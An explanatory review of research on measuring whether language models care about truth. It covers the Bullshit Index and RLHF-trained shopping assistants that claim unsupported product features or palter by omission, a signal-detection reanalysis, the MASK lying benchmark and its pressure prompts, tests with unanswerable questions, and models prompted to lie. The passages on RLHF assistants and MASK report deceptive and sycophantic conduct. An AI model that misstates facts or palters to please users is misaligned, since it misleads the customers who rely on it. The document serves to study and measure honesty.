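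The researchers made three versions of each scenario, 3,600 in all, by changing what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. The list of features showed that the product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it did not, or did not mention that feature. They chose the cheapest product because the customer would be most pleased to find the feature at the lowest price, which gave the assistant the strongest reason to exaggerate.

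The assistants were Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, each tested before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. Another language model read each reply and recorded whether the assistant had described the feature as present, absent or uncertain. Meta released these 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in 2023 and 2024. Current models are far more capable, so the size of the effect may be different in them.

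For Llama-3-8b, the share of replies that described the feature as present changed as follows:

| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In one scenario, a customer wanted a microwave oven with a quick-start button. The assistant's information listed the button for two ovens but didn't mention it for the third, which was the cheapest. Before RLHF, the assistant said it was unclear whether the cheapest oven had the button. After RLHF, it said that all three did and recommended the cheapest.

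When the assistant knew nothing about the feature, it had no basis for a positive claim, so making one was close to what Frankfurt had in mind, even if the claim turned out to be true. Llama-3-8b admitted uncertainty in 62.3% of these cases before training and 9.7% afterwards. The odds of an unfounded "yes" rose about 21-fold where information was missing and about 16-fold where it was negative. Liang and colleagues found the difference between these increases statistically significant.

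Liang and colleagues used Cramér's V to measure how closely the claims followed the information supplied. This statistic is 0 when two sets of categories are unrelated and 1 when each category in one set goes with exactly one in the other. V fell from 0.575 to 0.269, and they concluded that the model "becomes largely indifferent to the observed truth value". The Bullshit Index, calculated on the original 1,200 scenarios, rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355).

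Cramér's V compares claims with what the researchers told the assistant, whereas the index compares them with what the assistant appears to believe. To estimate the belief, the researchers asked the model whether the product had the feature and read the probability of its answer. They offered only "yes" and "no", so a model without the information couldn't indicate that it didn't know. When making claims, the assistant could say that it was uncertain, but y can only be 1 or 0, so the index depends on how those answers are coded.

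Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty. The test that Yamin and colleagues developed for medical decisions could check whether this matters. Among scenarios with the same p, the assistant's claims should be no more positive when the feature is present than when it is absent. If the claims are more positive, the index may make the assistant look more indifferent than it is.

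Liang and colleagues also sorted the scenarios by the model's belief and found that positive claims rose most where the belief was low. On their project page, they describe the trained assistant as "uncommitted" to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. The data fit that reading if the belief estimates were still accurate after training. The data also fit a model that has a lower threshold for saying "yes".

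### High scores for GPT-4o

Liang and colleagues report much higher scores for two larger models, 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, and interpret them as signs of substantial indifference. These scores are hard to interpret. They come from BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios in which an assistant recommends or sells something, such as a used car or an investment fund. For the index, the researchers kept only scenarios in which the assistant was told about a defect.

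An assistant that understood its instructions would believe nearly all of these defects were real, so its beliefs would hardly vary. If it believed every defect was real and disclosed every one, the index would be undefined, because a correlation can't be calculated without variation. The claim also differed from the one in the shop, because y recorded whether the assistant disclosed the defect. Saying nothing about it therefore counted the same as denying it.

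The published correlations don't match the published indices either. The paper gives correlations of −0.48 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.13 for GPT-4o, which would produce indices of 0.52 and 0.87. Correlations a tenth as large would produce the published indices, so the decimal points may be misplaced. Liang and colleagues describe the index as most suitable for fairly simple assistant tasks.

### Separating sensitivity from the response criterion

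The cut-off problem is an old one in psychology. Two people listening for a faint tone may hear equally well, but one reports a tone at the slightest suspicion and the other only when sure. Signal detection theory describes each listener with two numbers. Sensitivity (d′, or "d-prime") measures how well they distinguish a tone from silence, and the response criterion (c) measures how much evidence they need before saying "yes".

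Both come from the hit rate H, which is how often a person says "yes" when there is a tone, and the false-alarm rate F, which is how often they say "yes" when there is none:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F)).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the listener is equally likely to say "yes" with or without a tone. The value of c is negative when the listener tends to say "yes" and positive when the listener is reluctant to.

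In a study of truth indifference, the model's belief takes the place of the tone. H becomes the share of believed statements that the model calls true, and F the share of disbelieved statements that it calls true. Speaker B, with rates of 90% and 10%, has a d′ of 2.6 and a c of 0. Speaker C's rates are both 100%, which makes z infinite. Researchers commonly avoid this problem by adding half a response to each count. With 500 believed and 500 disbelieved statements, C then gets a d′ of 0 and a c of about −3.1. These values describe C sensibly, while the Bullshit Index is undefined for C. A consistent liar gets a negative d′.

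*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to models that must decide whether to act. On a test of when to use a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it in most cases, including many where it should not have. The two models were about equally good at distinguishing cases that needed the tool from cases that didn't, so gemma-2-9b needed to use it more often and Phi-3.5-mini less often.

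When each test case is labelled only "act" or "don't act", the criterion depends on the mix of cases in the test. Dong and colleagues therefore built a test with graded evidence. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and asks whether using the tool is wise. A rule scores how much closer the tool would bring the room to normal, from −3 to +3. They fitted a curve showing how the rate of "yes" answers rises with this score. The steepness of the curve gives the sensitivity, and the score at which it crosses 50% gives the criterion.

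Among 44 open models, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family. Size did not determine the criterion, since two releases of Mistral-Small-24B with the same number of parameters had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10.

The researchers also moved the criterion deliberately by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's activations. Steering raised one Mistral model's rate of tool use from 37% to 55% and lowered its criterion from 0.39 to −0.13. They then trained four models to imitate their own steered versions, which shifted the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity. Training on correct answers moved the criterion too, but it also raised sensitivity. A change in what a model says after training can therefore come from a change in either measure, and a single summary figure can't show which.

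A model may also prefer one of the answer words regardless of the question. Dong and colleagues tested for this by reversing the question, for instance by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. For four of the 16 models they tested this way, the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "No". In a similar check of the shopping assistant, the customer could ask whether the product lacks the feature.

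### What changed in the shopping assistant

The same formulas work on the shopping results if the information given to the assistant stands in for its belief. H is then the share of replies that claim the feature when it is present, and F the share that claim it when it is absent. Liang and colleagues published the percentages below. The values of d′ and c are calculated here from those percentages.

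| Model | Stage | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b | Before RLHF | 87.5% | 11.8% | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8b | After RLHF | 97.8% | 67.9% | 1.5 | −1.2 |
| Llama-2-7b | Before RLHF | 76.5% | 18.8% | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Llama-2-7b | After RLHF | 94.5% | 70.9% | 1.0 | −1.1 |

Both models became much more inclined to claim that a product had a feature, and both appear to have become somewhat worse at telling products that had it from products that did not. For Llama-3-8b, the change in criterion had the larger effect. Its rate of false claims about absent features rose from 12% to 68%. The rate would have risen to about 53% if the criterion had moved to −1.2 while d′ stayed at 2.3, and to about 21% if only d′ had changed.

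"Largely indifferent" is therefore too strong a description of what the assistant could still distinguish, since a d′ of 1.5 is well above zero. Its answers also kept some of their value to a customer. If the feature is present half the time, a "yes" from the original Llama-3-8b was right 88% of the time, and a "yes" from the trained version only 59%. But an outright "no", which the trained version gave much less often, was right 94% of the time before training and 96% after.

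Even the fall in d′ is uncertain. The formula assumes that the evidence varies equally whether the feature is present or absent. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested the equal-variance assumption on three models answering trivia questions. That test compared correct and incorrect answers, and the evidence was the length-adjusted probability a model gave to its own answer.

Cacioli varied the cut-off and plotted z(H) against z(F). If the two underlying distributions had equal variance, the plot would be a line with a slope of 1, and d′ would be the same at every cut-off. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, and was usually between about 0.5 and 0.8. When the slope is that shallow, a greater readiness to say "yes" is enough on its own to lower the d′ calculated from a single pair of rates.

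The line through the results for Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF has a slope of 0.52, and the corresponding line for Llama-2-7b has a slope of 0.61. Both slopes are within the range Cacioli found, so RLHF might have moved only the criterion, without reducing sensitivity. This is only a possible explanation, because Cacioli's slopes come from a different task and a different kind of evidence.

The data barely distinguish the two explanations. Under equal variation, if Llama-3-8b had kept its full sensitivity while making false claims 67.9% of the time, it would have recognised a present feature 99.7% of the time. The actual rate was 97.8%, and this gap of about two percentage points is the only evidence that the model lost sensitivity. To settle the question, researchers would need several pairs of rates from each version of the model, which they could get by asking it to grade its confidence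 or by reading the probabilities behind its claims.

The assistant's behaviour is still just as serious. By the simple measure used for speakers A, B and C, the gap between H and F, its dependence on the information fell from 76 points to 30. For most products without the feature, the assistant would have said "yes" whatever the information indicated. It became more indifferent to the truth in its claims, apparently because it needed much less evidence to say "yes", and only partly, if at all, because it distinguished the cases less well. The two causes may call for different remedies. The experiments by Dong and colleagues suggest that developers can move a criterion back without teaching a model anything new.

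The same doubt applies to the index's rise of 0.285. In the earlier example with evenly spread beliefs, moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the index by 0.35, even though the claims followed the beliefs by a fixed rule throughout.

### Sensitivity after other kinds of training

Training a text predictor into an assistant doesn't always reduce sensitivity. Cacioli compared the base version of Llama-3-8B with the version trained to follow instructions, and found that they separated their own correct and incorrect answers on trivia almost equally well, but their criteria differed by 0.48. This pattern resembles the cautious reading of the shopping result, in a model of the same family and size, although the comparison was exploratory.

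In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their trained versions and found changes in both directions. In one task, the models judged statements containing "not", such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock calculated d′ from the difference between the log probabilities of "True" and "False". This measure can reveal sensitivity even in a model that always gives the same answer.

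| Model | d′ before training | d′ after training |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The highest possible value on this test was 4.54. The base version of Apertus answered "False" almost every time, but a strong preference for "False" cannot explain its negative d′. Such a preference would shift all the answers equally, but this model leaned further towards "True" for false statements than for true ones. Its activations distinguished true from false statements perfectly, so the information was present but the answers did not reflect it.

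When the same models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, training lowered d′ by an average of 0.34. Laubrock found thousands of true-or-false questions in the training examples for OLMo 2 and Apertus, but no requests to identify AI writing. Training may improve the judgments that models practice while others get worse, though a search of the examples cannot prove this by itself. Laubrock's d′ also compares answers with the facts rather than with separately measured beliefs, so a lower value could mean that a model lacks the relevant knowledge or that it has the knowledge but doesn't use it.

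In the task on German texts, Laubrock also tested whether sensitivity (d′) and criterion are separate quantities in language models. Telling a model that 80% of the texts came from an AI, instead of 20%, should make it more likely to answer "AI" without helping it tell the texts apart. The criterion moved in the expected direction in 48 of 72 comparisons, and in the other 24 the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both percentages. Sensitivity changed by an average of 0.14, in no consistent direction. The two quantities are therefore well separated, but not perfectly, so small changes in d′ are somewhat suspect.

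### Paltering and other misleading language

An assistant can mislead a customer without making a false claim about the feature, so Liang and colleagues also counted four forms of misleading language. Empty rhetoric is fluent and persuasive but has no substance. Weasel words, such as "many experts say", avoid a definite commitment. Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence. Paltering is using true statements to create a false impression, usually by leaving something out.

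In one of their examples of paltering, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, a fine filter that helps people with allergies. The assistant's information shows that two of the vacuum cleaners have this filter, but gives no filter type for the cheapest one. After RLHF, the assistant recommends the cheapest as one that "may meet your requirement", then praises its price, its popularity and how easy it is to empty. It never mentions that its information doesn't show whether this cleaner has a HEPA filter.

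Paltering fits poorly with the idea of indifference to truth. Someone who misleads by omission has to know which facts would spoil the impression, so what they say can depend closely on what they believe. The Bullshit Index would miss much of this dependence because it records only whether the assistant asserted the feature, not what it left out.

The researchers had a language model, o3-mini, look for the four forms. All four became more common in the shop after RLHF. The reported increases were 57.8% for paltering, 55.6% for unverified claims, 39.8% for empty rhetoric and 26.8% for weasel words. Customer satisfaction also rose, and more than 80% of replies received the top rating. On BullshitEval, the increases were only 8 to 10%, which suggests the effect was strongest in the setting where training took place.

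These counts are less reliable than the claims about product features, because people don't agree on what counts as an example of each form. In a study with 1,200 participants, ten people judged each of 30 replies for each of four forms. Liang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and for unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words.

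The language model agreed with the majority of the human raters in 70 to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the raters agreed. But those were the clearest cases, and a majority means little when individual judgments are close to chance. In a second study, 300 participants saw the model's verdict and reasoning first, and 89 to 96% accepted the verdict. The researchers acknowledge that seeing it first probably influenced them.

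Weasel words are particularly hard to identify. The language model was told to treat "might", "could" and "some" as possible signs of them, but honest speakers use the same words to express doubt. In political tests, the model found weasel words in 91% of GPT-4o-mini's replies to one set of prompts about conspiracy theories. Some of those replies may be appropriately cautious rather than evasive, but both kinds are counted.

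Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each form harmed the customer. They scored how well each customer's final choice served them, then used a linear regression to estimate how the score changed when a reply contained one of the forms and the other three stayed the same. Before RLHF, the score was 0.49 lower with paltering and 0.58 lower with unverified claims, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. After RLHF, it was 0.89 lower with paltering and 0.53 lower with unverified claims. Weasel words lowered the score slightly before RLHF and had no clear effect afterward. Empty rhetoric had no clear effect at either stage.

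Some of the loss that the regression associates with paltering may come from the product itself. An assistant has most reason to leave something out when the cheapest product lacks what the customer needs, and that product would be a poor choice however the assistant described it. Comparing replies about the same product, with the same information, would give a better estimate of the harm caused by the omission.

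## Telling apart lies, honest errors and claims made without a belief

The Bullshit Index and d′ each summarise a whole set of claims, so neither shows whether a particular false claim was a lie or an honest mistake. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built a benchmark, MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), that sorts claims one at a time. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pressure a model to say something false, ask it the same thing neutrally, and compare the two answers.

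### How MASK labels a claim

Ren and colleagues published 1,000 of MASK's 1,500 examples and kept the rest private so they could notice if a model did well only on examples it might have seen in training.

Each example contains a proposition with one part left open. One leaves open whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was or was not above 5%. The true rate was 11.4%.

A pressure prompt then gives the model a reason to get this wrong. People wrote these prompts by hand, often as tasks such as drafting a press statement or a grant proposal. Suppose the prompt asks for a campaign press release that would read better if poverty had almost vanished, and the model writes that fewer than one American in twenty was poor.

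The researchers ask the question neutrally three times, in separate conversations. For yes/no propositions, they add two questions about related details. If the answers are inconsistent, MASK records that the model has no belief about the proposition.

Another language model, the judge, reads each reply and extracts the answer. It must treat "some people say" as no answer and "all scientific evidence indicates" as a definite one. Ren and colleagues considered asking the judge whether the two replies agreed, but found this unreliable, so an ordinary program compares the extracted answers instead.

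The program compares the claim with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the fact to measure accuracy. If the model's neutral answer is that the rate was above 5%, its press release is a lie and its belief is accurate. If its neutral answer is that the rate was below 5%, the press release is an honest error.

MASK's examples cover six kinds of situation. Some concern well-known facts, and others prompt the model to stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains false statements, or write disinformation. In the sixth kind, which makes up about a quarter of the examples, the model's instructions include the relevant fact, such as a company's private information. Ren and colleagues asked no neutral questions in these cases and assumed that the model believed what it was told. They left out prompts that contained new evidence for the falsehood,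 because the evidence might change what the model believed.

The MASK paper reports two checks of its procedure. In the first, the automated verdict on lying matched the researchers' hand labels in 86.4% of 150 examples. The second check, run only on GPT-4o, followed each of the model's pressured answers with a question meant to remove the pressure, for example by letting the model drop its role. Where MASK had labelled an answer honest or a lie, GPT-4o's own account matched the label 83.6% of the time.

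### The scores, from 2025 to 2026

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models that were widely used in early 2025. For 27 of them, they calculated how closely accuracy of beliefs and honesty each tracked the amount of computing used in training. They used a rank correlation, which is 100% when two rankings match and −100% when one reverses the other. The correlation was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty, so models trained with more computing tended to have more accurate beliefs but contradict themselves more often.

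The second figure depends on how MASK calculates its honesty score, which is the share of examples in which the model did not lie. Evasive answers and cases where the model had no stable belief therefore count towards the score. The table groups both under "neither". The last column, calculated here from the published percentages, excludes them and shows lies as a share of lies and honest answers combined.

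| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Honesty score | Lies among definite claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 49% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gets the best honesty score in the table, mostly because it rarely had a belief or gave an answer. When it did both, its answer contradicted its belief about half the time, roughly what random answers would produce on yes/no questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B have nearly the same score, although Claude gave more than twice as many honest answers.

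Ren and colleagues noticed this problem and repeated the analysis without the no-belief cases. The correlation between compute and honesty was still negative, but weaker. It disappeared when they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a single lie as failure. So the evidence that larger models lied more was weaker than it appears from the −59.9% correlation, though there was also no sign that size made them more honest.

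Later models score much higher. On the private examples, Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard lists Gemini 2.0 Flash at 49% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 72%, or 82% when Claude reasons before answering. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning reaches 95%, and the top entry is just over 96%. Developers now report MASK results in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In April 2026, Anthropic reported about 92% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy*.

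Not every developer's models have followed. In 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a lying rate of 71.9%, although xAI's safety framework had set a limit of 50%. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern for a model meant for programming, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one researcher's results, describes a similar split among seven newer models. Most were on or below the old trend line for honesty, but two were far above it and were also among the most accurate. Some developers have evidently found ways to make a capable model hold to its beliefs under this kind of pressure, so the 2025 trend reflected training more than model size.

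Small differences between the top scores mean little, however. The judge disagreed with the hand labels in about one case in seven, which is more than the share of lies left in a model scoring 95%. Published figures can also change. xAI corrected the MASK results in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after publishing it on 12 August. The scores also do not estimate how often models lie in everyday use. Scale Labs explains that contributors wrote the prompts to defeat particular models from 2024, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

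### A liar and an indifferent speaker get the same label

A lie also requires an intention to be believed. Ren and colleagues built this intention into the situations but did not test for it in each answer. The program detects contradictions between claim and belief, which an indifferent speaker also produces.

In the press release, the model may have lied, recognising that poverty was above 5% and choosing a figure to hide it. Or it may have produced bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, writing whatever suited a cheerful press release, and would have written the same if poverty had been below 5%. MASK labels both as lies. The label is also doubtful when a prompt openly asks for the falsehood, as about half of the disinformation prompts do, because the model may just be doing a writing task.

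GPT-4o's later admissions don't show whether it lied or made the claim without considering whether it was true. A speaker who never considered this can still check the claim against what it believes when it is no longer under pressure, and report that the claim was false.

The ten-run test rules out one simple kind of indifference, in which the model decides at random each time whether to lie. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of examples on a single run, and at least once in ten runs in 63.0% of them. If it had a 44.5% chance of lying on every run, it would have lied at least once in nearly every example. Instead, it reliably lied on some prompts and reliably didn't on others. But a speaker who always goes along with the pressure, whatever the truth, would be just as consistent.

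MASK always pushes towards the false answer. A better test would push towards the true answer just as often. Ren and colleagues did not run such a test, so the predictions in this table are inferences from the definitions, not experimental results.

| Speaker | Pushed towards what it believes | Pushed towards what it disbelieves |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | States its belief | States its belief |
| Indifferent, goes along with the pressure | States its belief | Contradicts its belief |
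| Liar, set on misleading the audience | Contradicts its belief | Contradicts its belief |

MASK covers only the right-hand column, where the last two speakers behave alike. In signal detection terms, it measures the false-alarm rate (how often a model asserts an answer it disbelieves) but not the hit rate (how often it asserts an answer it believes). It would therefore give the same score to any two models that, under pressure, assert the favoured answer 45% of the time when they disbelieve it. Suppose one of them also asserts that answer 45% of the time when it believes it, while the other does so 95% of the time. The first model's claims don't depend on its beliefs at all, but the second's depend on them considerably, with a gap of 50 percentage points between the two rates.

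The pressures in the two directions would have to be equally strong and come from the same kind of prompt. A prompt favouring the truth could also supply evidence that changes the model's belief, which is the failure Ren and colleagues tried to avoid.

The table would still fail to identify calculating liars, who tell the truth when it is convenient and so would fill it in exactly as an indifferent speaker does. Researchers could detect these liars by using the examples that supply a fact in the instructions and changing that fact. For example, a company representative who knows that 3% of a product's units fail might admit to 1%. If told instead that 10% fail, the representative may decide that 1% is no longer believable and admit to 3%. An indifferent speaker would quote the same convenient number both times.

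The cases that MASK sets aside also belong in such a test. If a model has no stable belief about a proposition, its answer can't contradict one, so MASK never labels the answer a lie, however confidently the model states it. According to Scale Labs, evasive and no-belief cases together make up 25 to 35% of examples, depending on the model. If researchers prompted a model towards each answer in turn on the no-belief propositions, a truth-sensitive model would keep saying that it didn't know, while an indifferent one would assert whichever answer the prompt favoured.

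### Questions a model should not be able to answer

Another way to study claims made without a belief is to ask about things a model cannot know. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) wrote 3,000 such questions, 750 of each of four kinds. The first kind asks about people, places, organisations and ideas that the researchers invented. The second asks about events after the model's training data ended, and the third about real but very obscure facts. In the fourth, the model gets a document in which a black-out marker replaces the one value it is asked for.

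They put the questions to 14 models in August 2026, with web search and step-by-step reasoning switched off. They used fixed rules to sort the replies into four groups: declined to answer, answered with a qualification, flatly correct, and flatly wrong. In a separate turn, the model rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

Three scores come out of this, each between 0 and 1. Restraint, R, is the share of questions the model declined or qualified. Avoidance of flat falsehoods, V, is one minus the share it answered flatly and wrongly. Calibration, K, is one minus the calibration gap, worked out as before with ten bands of confidence but using only the flat answers. The Epistemic Honesty Quotient combines them:

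EHQ = 0.30R + 0.45V + 0.25K.

Şenol and colleagues chose the weights in advance, giving most weight to V because they judged flat falsehoods the worst failure. R and V overlap heavily because they differ only by the share of flat, correct answers, and no correct answer is possible for invented things and blacked-out values.

| Model | R | V | K | EHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
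| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

These are the highest and lowest of the 14 totals, with three others between them. GPT-4o mini gave a flat, wrong answer to 65% of the questions.

A model that refuses everything could score high for restraint, but it would be as indifferent to the truth as speaker C, who says "true" to every statement. Şenol and colleagues tested for this by putting the missing value back into 259 of the documents. Models withheld an answer in 96.6% of cases when the value was missing and gave it correctly in 99.2% when it was there. They did both for 95.8% of the document pairs.

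For the documents, this is good evidence of truth sensitivity, because the model made the assertion when the evidence was present and not otherwise. The same can't be said for the institutes. The researchers did not pair the invented ones with real ones, so a model that declines to describe an invented institute may also decline to describe real ones.

Restraint also doesn't carry over well from one kind of question to another. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first of the 14 models on the documents but tenth on invented things, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked eleventh on the documents and first on invented things. Detecting that a page lacks a number seems to be a partly different skill from detecting that a person is unfamiliar, although 14 models are too few to show how separate the two skills are.

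The rules that sorted the replies were rather crude. Two people independently labelled 560 replies and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The rules agreed much less well with the final human labels, with a kappa of 0.41 for the four groups and 0.67 for the simpler split between holding back and answering flatly. On average, they underestimated how often models held back by 14 percentage points. The error was smaller for Claude models than for others, which exaggerated Claude's lead. The ranking is more trustworthy than the scores, because with the human labels the four Claude models still took the top four places and no model moved more than three places.

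Even a perfectly sorted set of replies would not show whether a false answer was an honest error. A model that describes an invented institute might consistently encode that the institute exists, perhaps because it resembles a real one, and its answer would then be an honest error. Or the model might have no belief about the institute and produce details that sound right. Repeating the question, as MASK does, would help distinguish these cases, since a model with a belief should give the same founding date every time and a model that is improvising probably would not. Şenol and colleagues asked each question once, at a temperature of zero, so their data can't distinguish them.

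### Good calibration with misleading confidence

Of the 14 models, GPT-5.4-mini has the second-best calibration but the second-lowest restraint. This is possible because calibration concerns the confidence a model reports when asked, while restraint concerns the wording of its answer. *The Polite Liar* argues that a model can have excellent calibration and still word its answers misleadingly.

The paper gives the example of a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence and gets exactly 35 right, so its calibration is perfect. But if it words every answer as "The answer is X", a reader has no sign that three in ten are wrong. A model with the same knowledge would serve the reader better if it stated its firm answers plainly and marked the doubtful ones.

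*The Polite Liar* contains no data, but the scores from Şenol and colleagues support its argument. GPT-5.4-mini answered 72% of the questions without qualification, and about one in eight of those answers was right. The difference between a model's average confidence and its accuracy can't be larger than its calibration gap, which was 37 points for GPT-5.4-mini, so its average confidence in those answers was at most 49%. The same calculation gives at most 53% for Claude 5 Sonnet, which gave unqualified answers far less often. Some of these answers may have carried a qualification that the sorting rules missed. Even so, both models seem to have stated as fact many answers that, when asked, they gave little more than a 50% chance of being right, or less.

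Calibration can't detect this gap between claim and belief. The paper proposes to measure it with the ratio of how confidently a model words a claim to how much evidence supports it. A ratio near 1 would mean that the two are in proportion, and a high ratio would mean bluster. The paper notes that nobody yet has a good way to measure how much evidence supports a claim. Comparing the wording with the model's own stated confidence would be easier and closer to a measure of honesty, provided that the stated confidence is a fair guide to belief.

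The confidence a model reports can be misleading. Şenol and colleagues told models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they declined to answer, but the models followed this instruction after only 7% to 80% of refusals, depending on the model. Some reported figures such as 95%, which apparently referred to confidence in the decision to decline. The calibration score therefore leaves out refusals.

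### Telling a model to lie or to bullshit

If lying takes more work than telling the truth, the amount of reasoning might help identify lies. People usually take longer to lie, because they have to hold back the truth and pick something else to say. A bullshitter doesn't need to work out the truth, so might answer fastest. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, tested both ideas on three models that write out reasoning before they answer.

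The researchers gave each model 210 four-option multiple-choice questions under three instructions. These told it to play a truth-teller, a liar or a bullshitter, who speaks "without regard for whether it is actually true or false". The researchers repeated the questions many times and counted the reasoning tokens, leaving out replies that broke the role, such as a true answer from a model playing the liar.

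| Model | Truth compared with lying | Truth compared with bullshit | Correct answers as a bullshitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 e4b | 10% fewer tokens | 9% fewer | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% fewer | 52% fewer | 76% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68% fewer | 75% fewer | 41% |

Lying did take more reasoning than telling the truth. But bullshit took about as much as lying in two models and more in Qwen, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Gemma skipped reasoning altogether in 28% of truthful replies but only 6% of lies and 8% of bullshit.

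The last column of the table suggests why. Someone who ignored the truth and picked at random would be right 25% of the time. GPT-OSS was right three times as often, so its answers still followed the truth closely. Gemma was right only half as often as chance, which is hard to do without recognising the correct answer and avoiding it. When told to bullshit, Gemma mostly lied, while GPT-OSS mostly told the truth. A speaker could score above or below 25% while ignoring the truth, for instance by always choosing the most striking option, but the reasoning that Morales and colleagues quote shows models working out what the role required.

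Morales and colleagues admit a weakness in their design that probably added to the length of the reasoning. Every question came with an instruction to think carefully, step by step, while the bullshitter's role included an instruction not to care whether the answer was true. Some of the extra tokens went on reconciling the two, and GPT-OSS's reasoning mentioned the conflict. Others may have gone on interpreting an unusual role or considering whether the instruction was a safety test. The study therefore shows that instructions to be untruthful lengthen reasoning, but it provides little evidence about how indifference affects length, since the instructions probably never produced much indifference. It also compared averages over many replies, so it doesn't show that the length of one reply can reveal a lie.

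### Recognising that an assertion requires belief

A speaker might be indifferent to truth because it has never learned that asserting a claim commits the speaker to believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that this commitment can make a sentence absurd to assert even when it is true. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, since it often rains without our knowing. But nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting the first half presents the speaker as having the belief that the second half denies.

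In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models recognise this. They built sentences of Moore's kind from 200 everyday propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and asked the models whether a speaker made sense in saying them. Like people, nearly all the models found these sentences less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than outright contradictions. Rewording the sentences made little difference, so the models were not just reacting to familiar wording.

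The models' answers also depended on whether Robin was asserting a sentence or only reading it aloud. When a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment, Robin reads that the side gate is closed, then adds, "but I don't believe that". This no longer sounds odd, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit anyone to it. Models that reasoned first accepted the sentence 53 percentage points more often in this setting. Acceptance rose only 6 points for an ordinary sentence and fell 4 points for "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which Robin was not reading.

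Zheng and colleagues then gave the models 12 situations that differed in the facts, in Robin's evidence and in Robin's belief, and asked how likely Robin was to say each of four things. In one, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't shake the feeling that it isn't, and believes it is unsafe. Most models predicted that Robin would say it was not safe. They seemed to follow the rule that people assert what they believe, even when their evidence supports the opposite.

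But the models did not apply this rule when they listened. If a listener reasons about the speaker, then

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation).

A listener who thinks Robin would never say a sentence in some situation should never infer that situation from hearing Robin say it. Each model also answered the reverse question of which situation Robin was likely to be in after saying one of Moore's sentences. Models with reasoning switched on often chose situations in which, by their own earlier answers, Robin would not have said the sentence. They did so in 27 to 58% of the possible cases, depending on the model family, compared with 2 to 34% without reasoning.

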